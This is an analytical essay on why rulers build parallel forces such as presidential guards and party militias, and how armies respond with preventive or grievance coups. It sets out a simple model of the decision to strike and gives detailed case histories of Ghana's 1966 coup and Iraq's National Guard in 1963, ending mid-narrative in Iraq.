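# New parallel security forces as triggers of army coups

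## Why rulers build a parallel force, and why an army might strike first

A parallel force is an armed body outside the army's chain of command that can fight in the capital. Presidential guards, party militias and armed police have all filled this role. Rulers build such forces mostly because they distrust their own soldiers, and a strong one does give them some protection. But building one is risky, because an army that sees a rival forming may seize power before the rival is ready. The standard example is Ghana, where soldiers overthrew President Kwame Nkrumah in 1966 after he had built up his own guard regiment.

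The regular army is the state's main ground force, under the defence ministry and the ordinary chain of command. Counterbalancing means checking the army with one or more parallel forces, which researchers often call "counterweights". In *How to Prevent Coups D'Etat*, a 2020 Hamilton College interview, the political scientist Erica De Bruin said a counterweight is useful because it reports to the regime independently of the military command and has access to the places a coup has to capture.

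Counterbalancing is one method of coup-proofing, which means anything a ruler does to prevent coups. In *Coup-Proofing*, Quinlivan (1999) studied the methods used in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. Besides counterbalancing, all three regimes put relatives and members of trusted groups in the posts that matter most in a coup, and had several security agencies watch the army and one another.

A ruler who keeps the army small to prevent a coup also makes it less able to fight rebels and other enemies, because an army strong enough to defeat rebels is also strong enough to remove the ruler. Sudduth (2016), in *Coup-Proofing and Civil War*, describes this trade-off as a long-standing theme of the field. A parallel force appears to offer a way around it. Quinlivan noted that a regime with one can risk keeping a much larger regular army, and can send it abroad with more confidence.

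The parallel force can be fairly small. According to Quinlivan, it must be loyal, large and close enough to engage disloyal troops around the few points that decide a coup, but it need not be able to win a civil war. It should carry the same kinds of weapons as army units, so that officers planning a coup have to take it into account. Iraq's Republican Guard was a single oversized mechanised brigade when the war with Iran began in 1980. Saudi planners in the 1970s also used geography, sending the regular army to bases on the edges of the country and placing National Guard garrisons between it and the capital. Quinlivan thought that police formations had failed to counterbalance heavily armed armies, whereas De Bruin counts militarised police and militias as counterweights too.

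A parallel force's age matters as much as its size in what follows. A force is new for the first year or so that it operates outside army command, and established once it has had time to recruit, arm and form interests of its own.

### How often coups happen, and how often they work

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt move by soldiers or other members of the state elite to unseat the sitting chief executive. An attempt succeeds if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. They found 457 attempts in 61 years, or seven to eight a year worldwide, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. *Coups and regimes* uses the same definition and gives a later total of 491, about half of them successful. Powell and Thyne still update the dataset, and added an attempt in Niger on August 29, 2026.

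Because plotters pick their moment, and officers who think they would lose mostly stay in barracks, that even split is not the chance that any given army would have on any given day. The count also leaves out plots and rumours, partly because governments have an incentive to invent them as an excuse for repression. If a new presidential guard set off ten conspiracies and the ruler's agents broke up nine of them before they could act, the data would show only one coup attempt.

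### What the army stands to lose

The army's most obvious loss is money. Jonathan Powell's *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force* (2014) argues that counterbalancing degrades a state's military capabilities because it diverts important resources. For example, a guard that trains on tanks needs tanks that the army would have wanted for itself.

A parallel force also threatens the army's status and role. The army was once the only body that could defend or remove a government, but now it has a competitor closer to the ruler. De Bruin (2021), in *6+1 Questions*, argues that this breeds resentment in the military, which can provoke new coup attempts. According to Hamilton College, she similarly found that when a peace agreement brings former rebels into the state after a civil war, incumbent elites fear losing status, which gives them new motives for a coup.

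A parallel force can also threaten army officers' careers. Rulers recruit these forces on the basis of special loyalties, since a guard that might side with the army is useless to them. Saddam Hussein restocked Iraq's Republican Guard with members of the ruling Baath Party and increasingly, Quinlivan writes, with men from Tikrit, his home town. An ambitious officer without the right party record and birthplace could see that the good commands were going to men who had them.

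Finally, a mature parallel force lowers the army's chance of winning a later coup. Troops who could once have driven up to the palace unopposed would have to fight their way in. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, drew on cross-national data and sixteen case studies and concluded that counterweights work mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist a coup, and less by making it harder for different forces to coordinate. Losing some of its power to remove the ruler may be the army's most serious loss, because a ruler who fears a coup has to keep the officers reasonably content, which protects the army's budget, its status and the officers' careers.

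### Grievance and prevention

These losses can push an army towards a coup in two ways. Officers may act out of grievance, angry at standing the army has already lost, or they may launch a preventive coup because they expect their position, or their chance of success, to be worse later. De Bruin's account stresses resentment and so leans towards grievance. Sudduth's review also describes preventive coups, in which officers who see the ruler preparing to cut their resources move first to protect the army's interests.

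Coups driven by grievance and preventive coups should differ in timing. An aggrieved army can act at any point after the injury, even years later, when the parallel force is fully armed. A preventive coup has to come before the new force is ready, but it can happen without any injury, even if the officers still have their full budget and all their commands.

Late coups are therefore easier to interpret than early ones. Fear of a guard's growth is a poor explanation for a coup against a guard that is already ten years old. When an army rises a few weeks after the ruler announces a guard, that fear could explain the coup, but so could resentment of the announcement itself. Telling the two motives apart requires knowing what the plotters thought was about to happen to them.

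### The decision to strike or wait

Gutmann, of the University of Hamburg, wrote in a note on De Bruin's book that a more game-theoretic treatment would have been welcome. The core of the decision is simple enough to put in one line. Let p be the army's chance of success if it strikes now, V the value of holding power, F the cost of failure and W the value of waiting. The army strikes when

pV − (1 − p)F > W

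The penalty F for a failed coup can include prison, exile or death, and *Coups and regimes* notes that it sometimes extends to the plotters' families.

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 0.5, V is 100 and F is 60. Striking is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 60 = 20. If the army's present position is worth 40, the army waits, even though it has a 50% chance of taking the whole state.

Now suppose the ruler announces a parallel force that, once ready, will cut the value of the army's position to 10 and its chance of a successful coup to 0.2. A coup then would be worth 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 60 = −28, so the army would not attempt one, and waiting is worth only 10. Striking today is still worth 20, so the army strikes now.

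| Situation | Chance of success now | Value of striking now | Value of waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No parallel force | 0.5 | 20 | 40 | Wait |
| New force announced | 0.5 | 20 | 10 | Strike |
| Force mature | 0.2 | −28 | 10 | Wait |

The army is exactly as strong in the second row as in the first. Only its prospects have changed.

Rearranging the inequality shows that a coup is worth trying only if its chance of success is above (W + F) / (V + F). This threshold falls from 62.5% before the announcement to 43.75% afterwards. If the army's chance of success then falls evenly from 50% to 20% over twelve months, a coup stops being worth trying after two and a half months, long before the new force is complete. The exact figure depends entirely on the invented numbers, but an army in this position has a reason to act early in the build-up.

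Suppose the ruler cuts the army's position to 10 but a coup's chance of success stays at 0.5. This is the grievance case. A coup is now attractive, but it will be just as attractive next year, so the officers have no reason to hurry. Suppose instead that the chance of success falls to 0.2 but the army keeps its position of 40. Waiting is still better than striking, so the officers have no reason to attempt a coup. They have a reason to strike early when both changes are coming, because by the time their position worsens, they will be unable to do anything about it.

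### Why a promise does not settle it

In this example, a coup is worth 20 to the army, so the ruler could avert one by promising to keep the army's position above 20. That promise should appeal to the ruler, who otherwise faces an even chance of losing office.

Once the parallel force is ready, striking is worth −28 to the army, and the ruler can cut the army's position to 10 without fear of a coup. Officers can work this out in advance. They face a commitment problem, in which a promise that would avert the fight is not believable because the ruler will later be able to break it. Even a ruler who means the promise today may think differently in two years, with a loyal brigade nearby and a budget to balance.

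*The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004) showed that the same mechanism drives formal models of coups, secessionist wars and preventive wars between states. The two sides in these models can know everything about each other's strength and still end up fighting. Powell showed that no peaceful and efficient settlement can hold if the amount one side can secure for itself, whatever the other does, will shift in a single period by more than the surplus a peaceful settlement would save. The speed of a build-up therefore matters a great deal. Modest concessions may always be enough to keep the officers on side if a ruler adds one company to the guard each year, but they may not be if the ruler imports a brigade's worth of armour in one summer.

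A ruler might sometimes avoid the need for a promise by paying the army in advance. But Powell points to a limit in Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's work on coups, where a poor majority in power tries to buy off a rich elite. The government can hand over only so much in any one period, so a large enough bribe has to include future payments, which nobody believes it will make. Paying soldiers also carries a risk, because Sudduth's review finds a consensus that extra resources make an army better able to carry out a coup. In the example above, every ten percentage points added to the army's chance of success raise the value of striking by 16, which would offset much of the bribe's intended effect.

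Civil War Paths' *Power-sharing and the risks of coups in post-conflict settings* describes the same difficulty in the military budgets of governments that have just ended a civil war. Without an active insurgency, these governments struggle to credibly promise to maintain military spending, and even an army that won its war may have its budget cut. Officers who expect cuts have a reason to obstruct the peace.

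### When the danger should peak

The inequality implies that the danger of a coup should be highest after a ruler announces a parallel force and before that force matures, while the army still has its old strength but can see that it is about to lose it. It also implies that a mature force should deter attempts, because by then the army would gain less from striking than from doing nothing. However, De Bruin's data suggest that established forces do more to make coups fail than to discourage soldiers from trying.

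However, rulers can do this arithmetic too. The closest published model, in Sudduth's (2016) *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, deals with purges of officers. A dictator chooses how severely to purge, and the elite then either strikes at once or waits. The purge takes effect only after a delay. A coup now succeeds with probability p₁, and a coup next period succeeds with probability p₂ / (1 + c), where p₂ is what the probability would have been without a purge and c is the purge's severity. A failed coup leaves the elite with nothing but carries no further penalty, so the elite waits as long as its chance next period is at least as good as its chance now.

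If the officers' chance of a successful coup is the same now as it will be later (p₁ = p₂), any purge provokes a coup. But if they are temporarily weak, with a chance of 0.2 now and 0.5 later, the dictator can purge up to a severity of 1.5 without provoking one, because that lowers their later chance only to 0.2. Sudduth argues that officers are temporarily weak just after a successful coup, when everyone has seen how much support the new leader has. Data on purges under 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003 supported the argument.

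Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif's badly timed move against Pakistan's army chief, Pervez Musharraf, in 1999 shows why the delay matters. Sharif dismissed Musharraf while he was out of the country. Musharraf's supporters refused to obey the replacement, and within 17 hours the army had taken the key state buildings and arrested Sharif.

Like a purge, raising a parallel force is visible to officers and takes time to have an effect. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) extends the argument about purges to counterbalancing, starting from the puzzle of how dictators manage it at all when the risk of military retaliation is so high. If rulers choose their moments well, many new forces will appear when the army is too weak to retaliate. A first year without a coup would then be poor evidence that creating a parallel force is generally safe, and the coups that do occur would disproportionately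 be against rulers who misjudged their officers.

Officers can also misjudge a ruler's plans, because they seldom have good information about them. Sudduth's review describes how they may conclude that the government is breaking its promises when it is keeping them. The inequality depends on the officers' own estimates of p and W, so a parallel force that is still mostly a rumour could be enough to tip it towards a coup.

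## Ghana, 1960–66: the President's Own Guard Regiment

Before the coup of 24 February 1966, Ghana's army officers heard rumours that Nkrumah planned to make his guard regiment of about 1,200 men several times larger. Most of the new battalions had not yet been formed when the army and police seized power. Baynham (1985) studied the guard closely in *Quis Custodiet Ipsos Custodes*, drawing partly on interviews with Ghanaian officers in 1974 and 1975.

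### From ceremonial unit to separate force

Ghana became independent in March 1957 with a British-led army of 5,700 men. It had 209 British officers and 29 Ghanaian ones. British command gave Nkrumah some protection. He later explained in *Dark Days in Ghana* (1968) that British officers were unlikely to join a revolt, partly because it would have caused Britain political trouble. After a Ghanaian captain was suspected of plotting to kill Nkrumah in 1958, the ruling Convention People's Party decided that it was safer to keep the British in command.

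The Congo crisis ended that policy. Ghana sent troops to the United Nations force there in 1960, and Nkrumah was soon urging the Congolese to get rid of their Belgian officers while British officers led his own men. On 22 September 1961 he dismissed the Chief of Defence Staff, Major-General Henry Alexander, and removed all other British officers from command. Ghanaians rose by up to two ranks to replace them. Baynham argues that Nkrumah lost his most reliable safeguard against a coup when the British left, and that he turned to rival security forces because he could not trust an all-Ghanaian officer corps as he had trusted the British.

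The idea for the President's Own Guard Regiment came from the office of the British Chief of Defence Staff. The army raised the unit in October 1960, with three light field guns for firing salutes. Its job was to protect visiting dignitaries and Flagstaff House, the president's residence in Accra. According to Africa Report (1966), a magazine that profiled Ghana's army two months after the coup, the guard also gave soldiers a rest from duty in the Congo and employed older men who were no longer fit for field service. Its members came from regular units, it stayed under army command, and nobody yet planned to separate it.

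After a grenade attack in the village of Kulungugu on 1 August 1962 killed several people and left shrapnel in Nkrumah's back, he ordered a second guard battalion. Early in 1963 he put the regiment into a new National Security Service, which reported to his office instead of the Ministry of Defence. The service also included Military Intelligence, which checked the loyalty of officers, and a Special Intelligence Unit, which watched civilians. Cubans trained its bodyguards. Soviet advisers trained a counter-intelligence branch that watched the service itself.

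In January 1964 a police constable shot at Nkrumah in the grounds of Flagstaff House. Nkrumah imprisoned eight senior policemen and eventually disarmed the police, who until then had been a partial check on the army. In 1965 he also moved their security intelligence work to his office.

In July 1965 Nkrumah formally took the regiment out of army command and moved most defence business from the ministry to a secretariat in his office. On 28 July he dismissed the army's two most senior officers, Chief of Defence Staff Major-General Stephen Otu and his deputy, Major-General Joseph Ankrah. He gave one of the top posts to Charles Barwah, his military confidant.

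### Two chains of command

By February 1966 the guard had about 50 officers and 1,200 men. Africa Report puts the number of men at 1,142, which seems too exact. The guard's commander, Lieutenant-Colonel D. G. Zanlerigu, had taken an internal-security course in Moscow. Baynham writes that even before the formal break, Zanlerigu and Otu had furious arguments about who was in charge. Zanlerigu maintained that he took orders directly from Nkrumah as Commander in Chief. Otu protested that an army could not have two chains of command.

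The guard's weapons came mainly from the Soviet Union and included armoured cars, field artillery and AK-47 rifles. Its men had special uniforms with knee-length jackboots. Kawa's *The first Ghana coup, 1966*, a Ugandan teaching text, describes a regular army short of boots, uniforms and serviceable weapons, with only 40% of its vehicles fit for the road.

Much of the evidence for how officers felt about this contrast comes from the plotters. Afrifa, one of the two army officers who started the plot, complained in *The Ghana Coup* (1967) that many soldiers lacked equipment and clothing by December 1965, while members of the guard "were receiving kingly treatment". His book has a preface by Kofi Busia, the former opposition leader. Another participant, then a major commanding the Second Battalion, told Baynham that the guard had become "an empire within an empire".

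The coup's leaders had good reason to describe the government they overthrew as intolerable, so their complaints need checking against the budget. Defence rose from 3.8% of government spending in 1959–60 to an estimated 8.4% in 1965, when it came to about 16.7 million Ghanaian pounds. Ankrah put the cost of the guard at more than £500,000. Even if the true figure was twice that, the guard cost only about 6% as much as the rest of the armed forces. Spending on that scale seems unlikely to have left the whole army short of boots. A more likely cause is the army's own growth, from 5,700 men to about 14,000 in less than nine years. Afrifa himself blamed the shortage of housing on Nkrumah's "rash military expansion scheme".

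So the guard probably did the army little material harm. The officers minded that it came first and worried about how large it would become. Baynham found that regular officers had seen skeleton plans for a guard of three to five battalions, when the whole army, including the guard, had only nine. However, his source was an interview, eight years later, with the major who had called the guard an empire. In practice the guard grew slowly. Three and a half years after Nkrumah ordered the second battalion, it consisted of two companies.

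Officers were also watching the party. Nkrumah announced a People's Militia in late 1965, after earlier secret plans for one. Africa Report called it highly improbable that the government could or would have trained the volunteers, let alone armed them. But Emmanuel Kotoka, the colonel who led the coup, took the idea seriously. According to Nkrumah, Kotoka said on a visit to New York some months after the coup that the president had been building a militia, and asked, "Who can tolerate that?"

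Nkrumah's own book suggests that officers who suspected in 1965 that he would rather have a different army were right. He wrote that he could not abolish the Ghanaian army, "though this would have been an ideal course", because Ghana needed soldiers to have influence in the rest of Africa. Once the continent had a union government, he wanted to replace professional armies with armed peasants and workers. His account gives no timetable for doing so in Ghana.

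### 24 February 1966

Many people later claimed credit for the coup. In *The Barrel of a Gun* (1970), a study of African coups, the South African journalist Ruth First compares the rival versions. The official version, which the police commissioner, John Harlley, gave three weeks after the coup, described a long and careful conspiracy with himself at its centre. It helped to justify giving the police half the seats on the new ruling council. She thought that most of this conspiracy was talk. The plan that worked took shape in early February 1966, when Kotoka, who commanded the 2nd Brigade in Kumasi, and Afrifa, his staff officer, spent five hours alone together on the road. On 15 February Kotoka and Harlley set the date, knowing by then that Nkrumah would be on his way to Hanoi with proposals for ending the Vietnam War.

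Kotoka and Afrifa told very few people. On 23 February about 600 men in 35 vehicles set out for Accra, supposedly to test their readiness for action against Rhodesia, where a white minority government had declared independence from Britain the previous November. The plotters realised only at the last minute that they would fail without the 1st Brigade in Accra and its armoured cars. Kotoka approached the brigade's commander, Colonel Albert Ocran, a few hours before the start. Ocran agreed because he thought he could hardly explain away 600 men already on the road. He then tried to have the operation postponed, but it was too late.

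Ocran needed a story for his troops, and he decided to tell them they were putting down a mutiny by the guard regiment. "I knew this would go down very well," he said later. This may be the best single piece of evidence for how the army felt about the guard, because Ocran's career, and possibly his life, depended on choosing a story that soldiers would act on without much thought.

The coup began badly, with Ocran's men making some of their arrests too early. Soldiers sent for Barwah, who was commanding the army while the Chief of Defence Staff was abroad, shot him when he resisted. According to Nkrumah, Kotoka fired the shots himself, in front of Barwah's wife and children, and also had seven security men killed. Graphic Online's *February 24, 1966* reports that nine soldiers died guarding Barwah. Zanlerigu escaped, through a window according to Nkrumah, and reached Flagstaff House in time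 to warn the guard.

Kotoka announced on the radio at 6 a.m. that the army and police had taken over, while the fight for Flagstaff House was still undecided. The attacking company was well below strength because one of its platoons had broken down on the road, and Ocran's brigade had not arrived. Ocran was in the operations room at the Ministry of Defence, where the heads of the navy and air force were trying to rally the army against the coup. For hours he took their orders and stalled. Eventually he had the two commanders arrested, pretending to be under arrest himself, and went to catch up with his troops, three hours late.

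The guard's other main unit, in the Shai Hills 32 miles from the capital, could have come to Zanlerigu's aid but never moved. First attributes this to Lieutenant-Colonel John Addy, an officer in Kotoka's confidence, who had paid a social call on the unit's commander, Major Tetteh. Addy sympathised with Tetteh about his delayed promotion, then advised him, as if in passing, not to move his troops if anything ever happened. On this account, a large part of the guard Nkrumah had built to resist a coup stayed out of the fight because of its commander's delayed promotion and his friendship with an army officer.

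Reinforcements reached Flagstaff House by mid-morning, and most of the defenders gave up. Nkrumah writes that they surrendered only after the attackers threatened to blow up the house where his wife and children were sheltering. *Initial Measures of New Regime* (1966), in the contemporary news digest Keesing's Record of World Events, reported that some guards held out until the next day.

Accounts differ widely on the number of troops on each side. Keesing's Record of World Events puts the guards at Flagstaff House at about 200. Nkrumah says there were about 30 when the alarm was raised and fewer than 100 at the height of the fighting, against some 600 attackers. Ocran told reporters that the operation involved two brigades with a total of 3,000 men. The figures for the attackers are compatible if the 600 were Kotoka's column and the 3,000 were everyone under the plotters' command, many of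 whom did little until the outcome was fairly clear. Nkrumah's side had reason to understate the number of defenders, to make their resistance look heroic, and the plotters had reason to overstate it, to make their own slow progress look less embarrassing.

Estimates of the death toll differ widely. Ocran said that no more than 27 people died, including seven soldiers on his side and between 10 and 20 guards. Nkrumah's estimate was about 1,600. He included civilians killed in the looting and robbery of the following days, but he gave no breakdown and relied on visitors and letters that reached him in exile in Guinea. The new government had an interest in a low figure, and Nkrumah in a high one. Ocran's total is plausible for the fighting alone, though it leaves little room for anyone killed away from Flagstaff House. Nkrumah's is very hard to believe without more evidence than he offered.

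The new rulers disbanded the guard. Fourteen months later, in April 1967, junior soldiers attempted a coup and killed Kotoka. According to Nkrumah, about 25 of them took Flagstaff House, and its garrison surrendered at once. He told the story to mock Kotoka, but it is a useful comparison with 1966, when a half-built guard, fighting with perhaps a tenth of its men, held the same building for several hours and nearly defeated the coup.

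### How much the guard explains

Baynham called the creation of rival forces the most vital background feature of the coup and argued that fear of "being squeezed out of existence" had united the officers against Nkrumah. He thought the army would have withered away if Nkrumah had finished building his security service. Kawa quotes Ruth First as saying that the army struck "largely if not entirely" to protect itself from the guard. Kawa thinks this goes too far and points out that the officers made early arrangements to hand power back to civilians.

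Nkrumah blamed the coup mainly on the police chiefs, the old opposition and foreign governments, but he also wrote that some officers supported it because they feared competition from the militia and the guard and believed he was building a "private army". This admission is more credible than most of his book because it did not support his main argument.

The new government, by contrast, used the guard to justify the coup. In his first justification, Ankrah accused Nkrumah of setting up a private army in violation of the constitution. Harlley went further and argued that, because Nkrumah had raised an unconstitutional army around himself, a policeman could lawfully call in the constitutional army to arrest him. Complaining about the guard was therefore more respectable than admitting to worries about promotion, so some officers may have exaggerated their objections to it.

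Baynham also notes that the plotters attacked the guard first. This is weak evidence of why they acted, because anyone trying to seize power in Accra, whatever their motive, would have had to deal with the armed men around the president's house.

His claim that fear united the officers fits poorly with First's narrative. Kotoka confided in no battalion commander, Ocran joined only hours beforehand and then hedged, and the chiefs of the navy and air force worked against the coup until they were arrested. Hardly anyone in the army command knew the coup was coming. The officers did share a reluctance to fight for Nkrumah once it had started. Africa Report noted that the guard was the only force that offered armed resistance. Hostility to the guard probably explains why nobody came to its rescue better than it explains why Kotoka and Afrifa acted.

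### The rival explanations

Of the rival explanations for the coup, the dismissal of Otu and Ankrah has the strongest testimony behind it. EAUMF's *February 24, 1966*, a short history of the coup, reports that Afrifa named the forced retirement of the army's senior officers as the main reason for it. But the dismissals may have been part of the dispute over the guard. Ankrah said that Nkrumah forced him and Otu out because they had protested against the removal of the guard from army command. If so, the dismissals showed other officers what happened to generals who objected to the guard, and they were not a separate cause of the coup.

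Nkrumah gave a different reason. He described Ankrah as lazy and unreliable, and said both generals had told him of anonymous letters inviting them to join plots. Even if they had refused, he wrote, their names were now associated with treason. First's account supports part of this. She writes that conspirators sounded out both men in mid-1965 about a coup to coincide with a Commonwealth conference, that each agreed to act only if the other did, and that Military Intelligence learned something of the plan.

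If Nkrumah knew in mid-1965 that his generals had at least been asked to join a plot, he may have detached the guard because the army was already dangerous. The coup would then have followed the detachment partly because both came from the same mutual suspicion. Some of the plotters had certainly been willing to stage a coup for a long time. Nkrumah says Afrifa boasted of having thought of a coup as early as 1961. The Legon Observer (1967), a Ghanaian magazine, quotes a passage in which Afrifa describes trying to turn an earlier exercise of about 1,000 men at Elmina, on the coast, into a dash for Accra.

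The shake-up of July 1965 also gave the conspirators their opportunity. Until then Kotoka had been a quartermaster at the Ministry of Defence with no troops to command. He received a brigade in the reshuffle that followed the generals' removal, and although it was 170 miles from the capital, it was close enough to be used in the coup.

The prospect of being sent to Rhodesia explains the coup's timing fairly well. Nkrumah had talked of sending the army to fight there since November 1965, and on 14 March 1966 Kotoka gave this as part of the reason for deposing him. Officers had good reason to dread such an expedition because their trucks did not work. Nkrumah claims that the plotters told their men they would be sent to both Rhodesia and Vietnam, and that Russians were arriving at Flagstaff House through a secret tunnel. A deployment to Rhodesia would also have made the guard more worrying,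 since Zanlerigu's regiment would have been the strongest force in Accra while the army was fighting thousands of miles away, but no source shows the plotters making that argument.

Ghana's economy was in a terrible state. Foreign reserves had fallen from about £240 million in 1957 to £12 million at the end of 1965, and the price of cocoa, the main export, had collapsed. The new government claimed that the cost of living had risen by 56%, and wages had been under an official freeze since 1962. This helps to explain why crowds celebrated in Accra, but it is weaker as a trigger for the coup because the decline had gone on for years. An unpopular cut in the price paid to cocoa farmers came two days before the coup, but the plotters had chosen their date a week before the cut. Nkrumah had earlier raised officers' pay to roughly the level of the civil service. In 1961 a new second lieutenant earned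 £663 a year, against £680 for a graduate entering the civil service.

Soldiers elsewhere in the region had just shown how easily an army could seize power. The army took over in Dahomey in December 1965 and in Upper Volta, on Ghana's northern border, in early January. On 15 January young officers in Nigeria killed the federal prime minister. Ankrah said that the decision to act in Ghana came about three weeks before the coup, or roughly three weeks after the one in Nigeria. The Nigerian example could well have reassured some of the Ghanaian officers. It cannot explain why they wanted Nkrumah gone, and several of them had wanted that long before the Nigerian coup.

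Some of the plotters had private reasons to hurry. Nkrumah wrote that an inquiry into diamond smuggling had found evidence against Harlley and his deputy, Anthony Deku, and that they feared exposure. According to First, there was a strong rumour that Nkrumah meant to arrest both men on his return from Hanoi, and he later confirmed it. She adds that Kotoka was nervous about how long he would keep his command. These motives are also preventive, but Harlley and Deku faced a criminal investigation that would have been just as serious without the guard. The police force had more cause to resent Nkrumah's security service than the guard, because the service had taken over much of its intelligence work.

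Nkrumah accused the embassies of the United States, Britain and West Germany of taking part in the plot. He also repeated, without giving evidence, an allegation that the American ambassador had offered the plotters $13 million. Ruth First thought that the question of foreign involvement had to stay open. She showed that Western governments and lenders had refused Nkrumah help in 1965 or attached conditions to it, and concluded that this at least meant officers could expect a warm welcome if they removed him.

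The release of official records has kept the argument over foreign involvement going. On the coup's sixtieth anniversary, Graphic Online's *Ghana's interrupted revolution, legacy of 1966 Coup* (2026) cited declassified intelligence archives and diplomatic records to support the view that the coup was more than a domestic correction and compromised Ghana's sovereignty. Janata Weekly's *How Did a Fateful CIA Coup—Executed 55 Years Ago this February* (2021) blames the CIA outright. It quotes a memo of 12 March 1966 in which Robert Komer, a White House security adviser, described the coup to President Lyndon Johnson as "another example of a fortuitous windfall". The memo shows that Washington was delighted. The word "fortuitous" suggests luck more than planning, although an official would not necessarily mention covert work in such a note. Foreign encouragement is also compatible with fear of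 the guard, because outsiders could have made the officers more confident of success without supplying their reasons for wanting it.

### What the timing supports

The founding of the guard did not provoke a coup. The regiment existed for more than five years before the army moved against Nkrumah, and for much of that time the army staffed and commanded it. Officers did not rebel when Nkrumah ordered a second battalion in 1962, or when he put the guard into his National Security Service the following year. They staged the coup about seven months after he removed the guard from army command, while plans for a much larger guard were circulating in the officers' messes.

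That timing fits a preventive coup. The fighting at Flagstaff House suggests that the officers also judged their chances correctly. They almost failed against one or two hundred guards, and the same plan would probably have been hopeless against three battalions with armoured cars and a loyal commander in the Shai Hills.

Seven months is also a natural delay for a coup driven by grievance, especially one that had to wait for the president to leave the country. Afrifa and the major interviewed by Baynham, in their own words, mostly complained about existing unfairness, such as the guard's equipment and privileges. Fear about the future appears in Kotoka's remark about the militia and in the rumoured battalions, and is most explicit in Baynham's conclusions. The officers were probably both resentful and afraid, and the surviving testimony does not show which feeling was stronger. Neither feeling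 made a coup inevitable, since neighbouring Côte d'Ivoire also acquired a parallel force in the 1960s and its president survived.

How the case should be counted depends on the guard's starting date. The guard was new when the army attacked it if it is dated from July 1965, when it left army command, but about three years old if it is dated from its transfer to the security service. A researcher who dated it from October 1960 would record a coup against a well-established guard, and Ghana would then count as evidence against the theory it is usually cited to support.

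## Iraq in 1963 and Mali in 1968: party militias and the armies that disarmed them

The ruling parties of Iraq and Mali each built a militia with thousands of members who answered to the party, whereas Nkrumah's guard was a small regiment with armoured cars and field guns. The Iraqi army destroyed the militia there in November 1963, when it was nine months old, and junior officers in Mali disarmed the six-year-old militia in November 1968. Both met little resistance.

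### Why the Ba'ath Party wanted its own force

The Ba'ath Party, a pan-Arab socialist movement that two Syrian students founded in the early 1940s, came to power in Baghdad on 8 February 1963, when officers working with it overthrew the military ruler, Abd al-Karim Qasim. Country Studies, a handbook series from the US Library of Congress, puts the party's active membership in Iraq at fewer than 1,000, with little support in the officer corps or the army at large.

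The Ba'ath Party depended on soldiers who did not belong to it. According to *Iraq 1963* (Sorby, 2009), the party's young and unknown leaders wanted an older, established figure at the head of the regime. They chose Colonel Abd al-Salam Arif, an admirer of Egypt's President Nasser, made him president and a field marshal, and expected him to be mainly a figurehead. A Ba'athist officer, Ahmad Hasan al-Bakr, became prime minister. The most powerful man in the government was Ali Salih al-Saadi, a civilian who led the party in Iraq and became interior minister. Many important army commands went to officers outside the party, including Arif's brother, whom the new government brought out of retirement to command the Fifth Division.

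The party created the National Guard on the day of the coup and handed out weapons while the fighting was still going on. The Guard's immediate enemies were the Communists, who had come into the streets to defend Qasim. But Sorby thinks Saadi and his associates also saw it as a potential check on the pan-Arab officers they governed with, and perhaps on Ba'athist officers who might try to take over the party. Country Studies gives a simpler account, in which Saadi alienated the army by relying on the Guard to make up for the party's weakness there.

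The Guard grew from no more than 5,000 members on 8 February to 21,000 in May and 34,000 by August, or roughly 5,000 new members a month. Sorby takes all three figures from Hanna Batatu's 1978 history of Iraq's social classes and revolutionary movements. The August figure is widely repeated, for instance in *Ramadan Revolution*, an archived Wikipedia article. The figures do not show whether the Guard was still growing in the autumn, when the army moved against it. They also count members, who were civilians with green armbands and guns rather than trained soldiers. Even so, the Guard grew far faster than Nkrumah's guard, which took more than five years to reach 1,200 men.

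### What the Guard did

The ruling council ordered the Guard "to annihilate anyone who disturbs the peace", according to *Ramadan Revolution*. Its members arrested, tortured and killed suspected Communists and supporters of Qasim. Sorby estimates that the campaign had 3,000 victims. Guard members also arrested people with no connection to politics to settle personal scores, and there were cases of rape. In April the party's co-founder, Michel Aflaq, privately reprimanded the Iraqi leaders for "a policy of murder and torture". By the time the party's leadership in Iraq raised the problem with the ruling council, it was too late to do much.

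The persecution of Communists harmed the army, even though the victims in this account are overwhelmingly civilians and the pan-Arab officers disliked the Communists. The Soviet Union responded by almost stopping its arms deliveries, and in June the government went to war with the Kurds in the north. The army captured the easier parts of Kurdistan, but the campaign then became expensive and demoralising, and the army was short of Soviet supplies partly because of what a party militia was doing in Baghdad.

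The Guard also fought in the streets with the Movement of Arab Nationalists, which, like many officers, supported Nasser. Iraq's senior commanders eventually demanded that the government dissolve the Guard. Saadi successfully resisted, even though he no longer ran the interior ministry, which was formally responsible for the Guard. The ministry had gone to Hazim Jawad, one of his main rivals in the party, in a reshuffle in May, but Jawad evidently did not gain control of the Guard.

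### November 1963

Jawad and the foreign minister, Talib Shabib, wanted to postpone socialism and keep the party's alliance with the nationalist officers. They knew how much the Guard's growth alarmed those officers. Saadi, by contrast, announced in September that he was a Marxist. At a party congress in Damascus in October, he had Jawad and Shabib removed from the National Command, the body that led the Ba'ath across the Arab world. On 1 November the Guard's commander, Mundhir al-Wandawi, was dismissed but refused to step down.

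The party split openly on 11 November, at an emergency conference in Baghdad. Saadi's group tried to expel Bakr, along with the defence minister, the chief of the general staff (Tahir Yahya) and the air force commander (Hardan al-Tikriti). This was reckless, because these were the Ba'athists with the most influence over the armed forces. Jawad and a group of officers took over the meeting and forced through a new leadership. They drove Saadi and four of his colleagues straight to the airport, where a military plane took them to Madrid.

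The Guard protested in the streets the next day. On 13 November the new leadership published the names of its sixteen members, including Wandawi, possibly because his rivals hoped to calm his men. That evening Aflaq and other members of the National Command arrived from Damascus to mediate. They decided to purge both extremes and deported Jawad and Shabib to Beirut, which meant that the party had exiled the leaders of both its main factions in less than a week. Then they issued a statement suggesting they would run Iraq themselves, which offended almost everyone.

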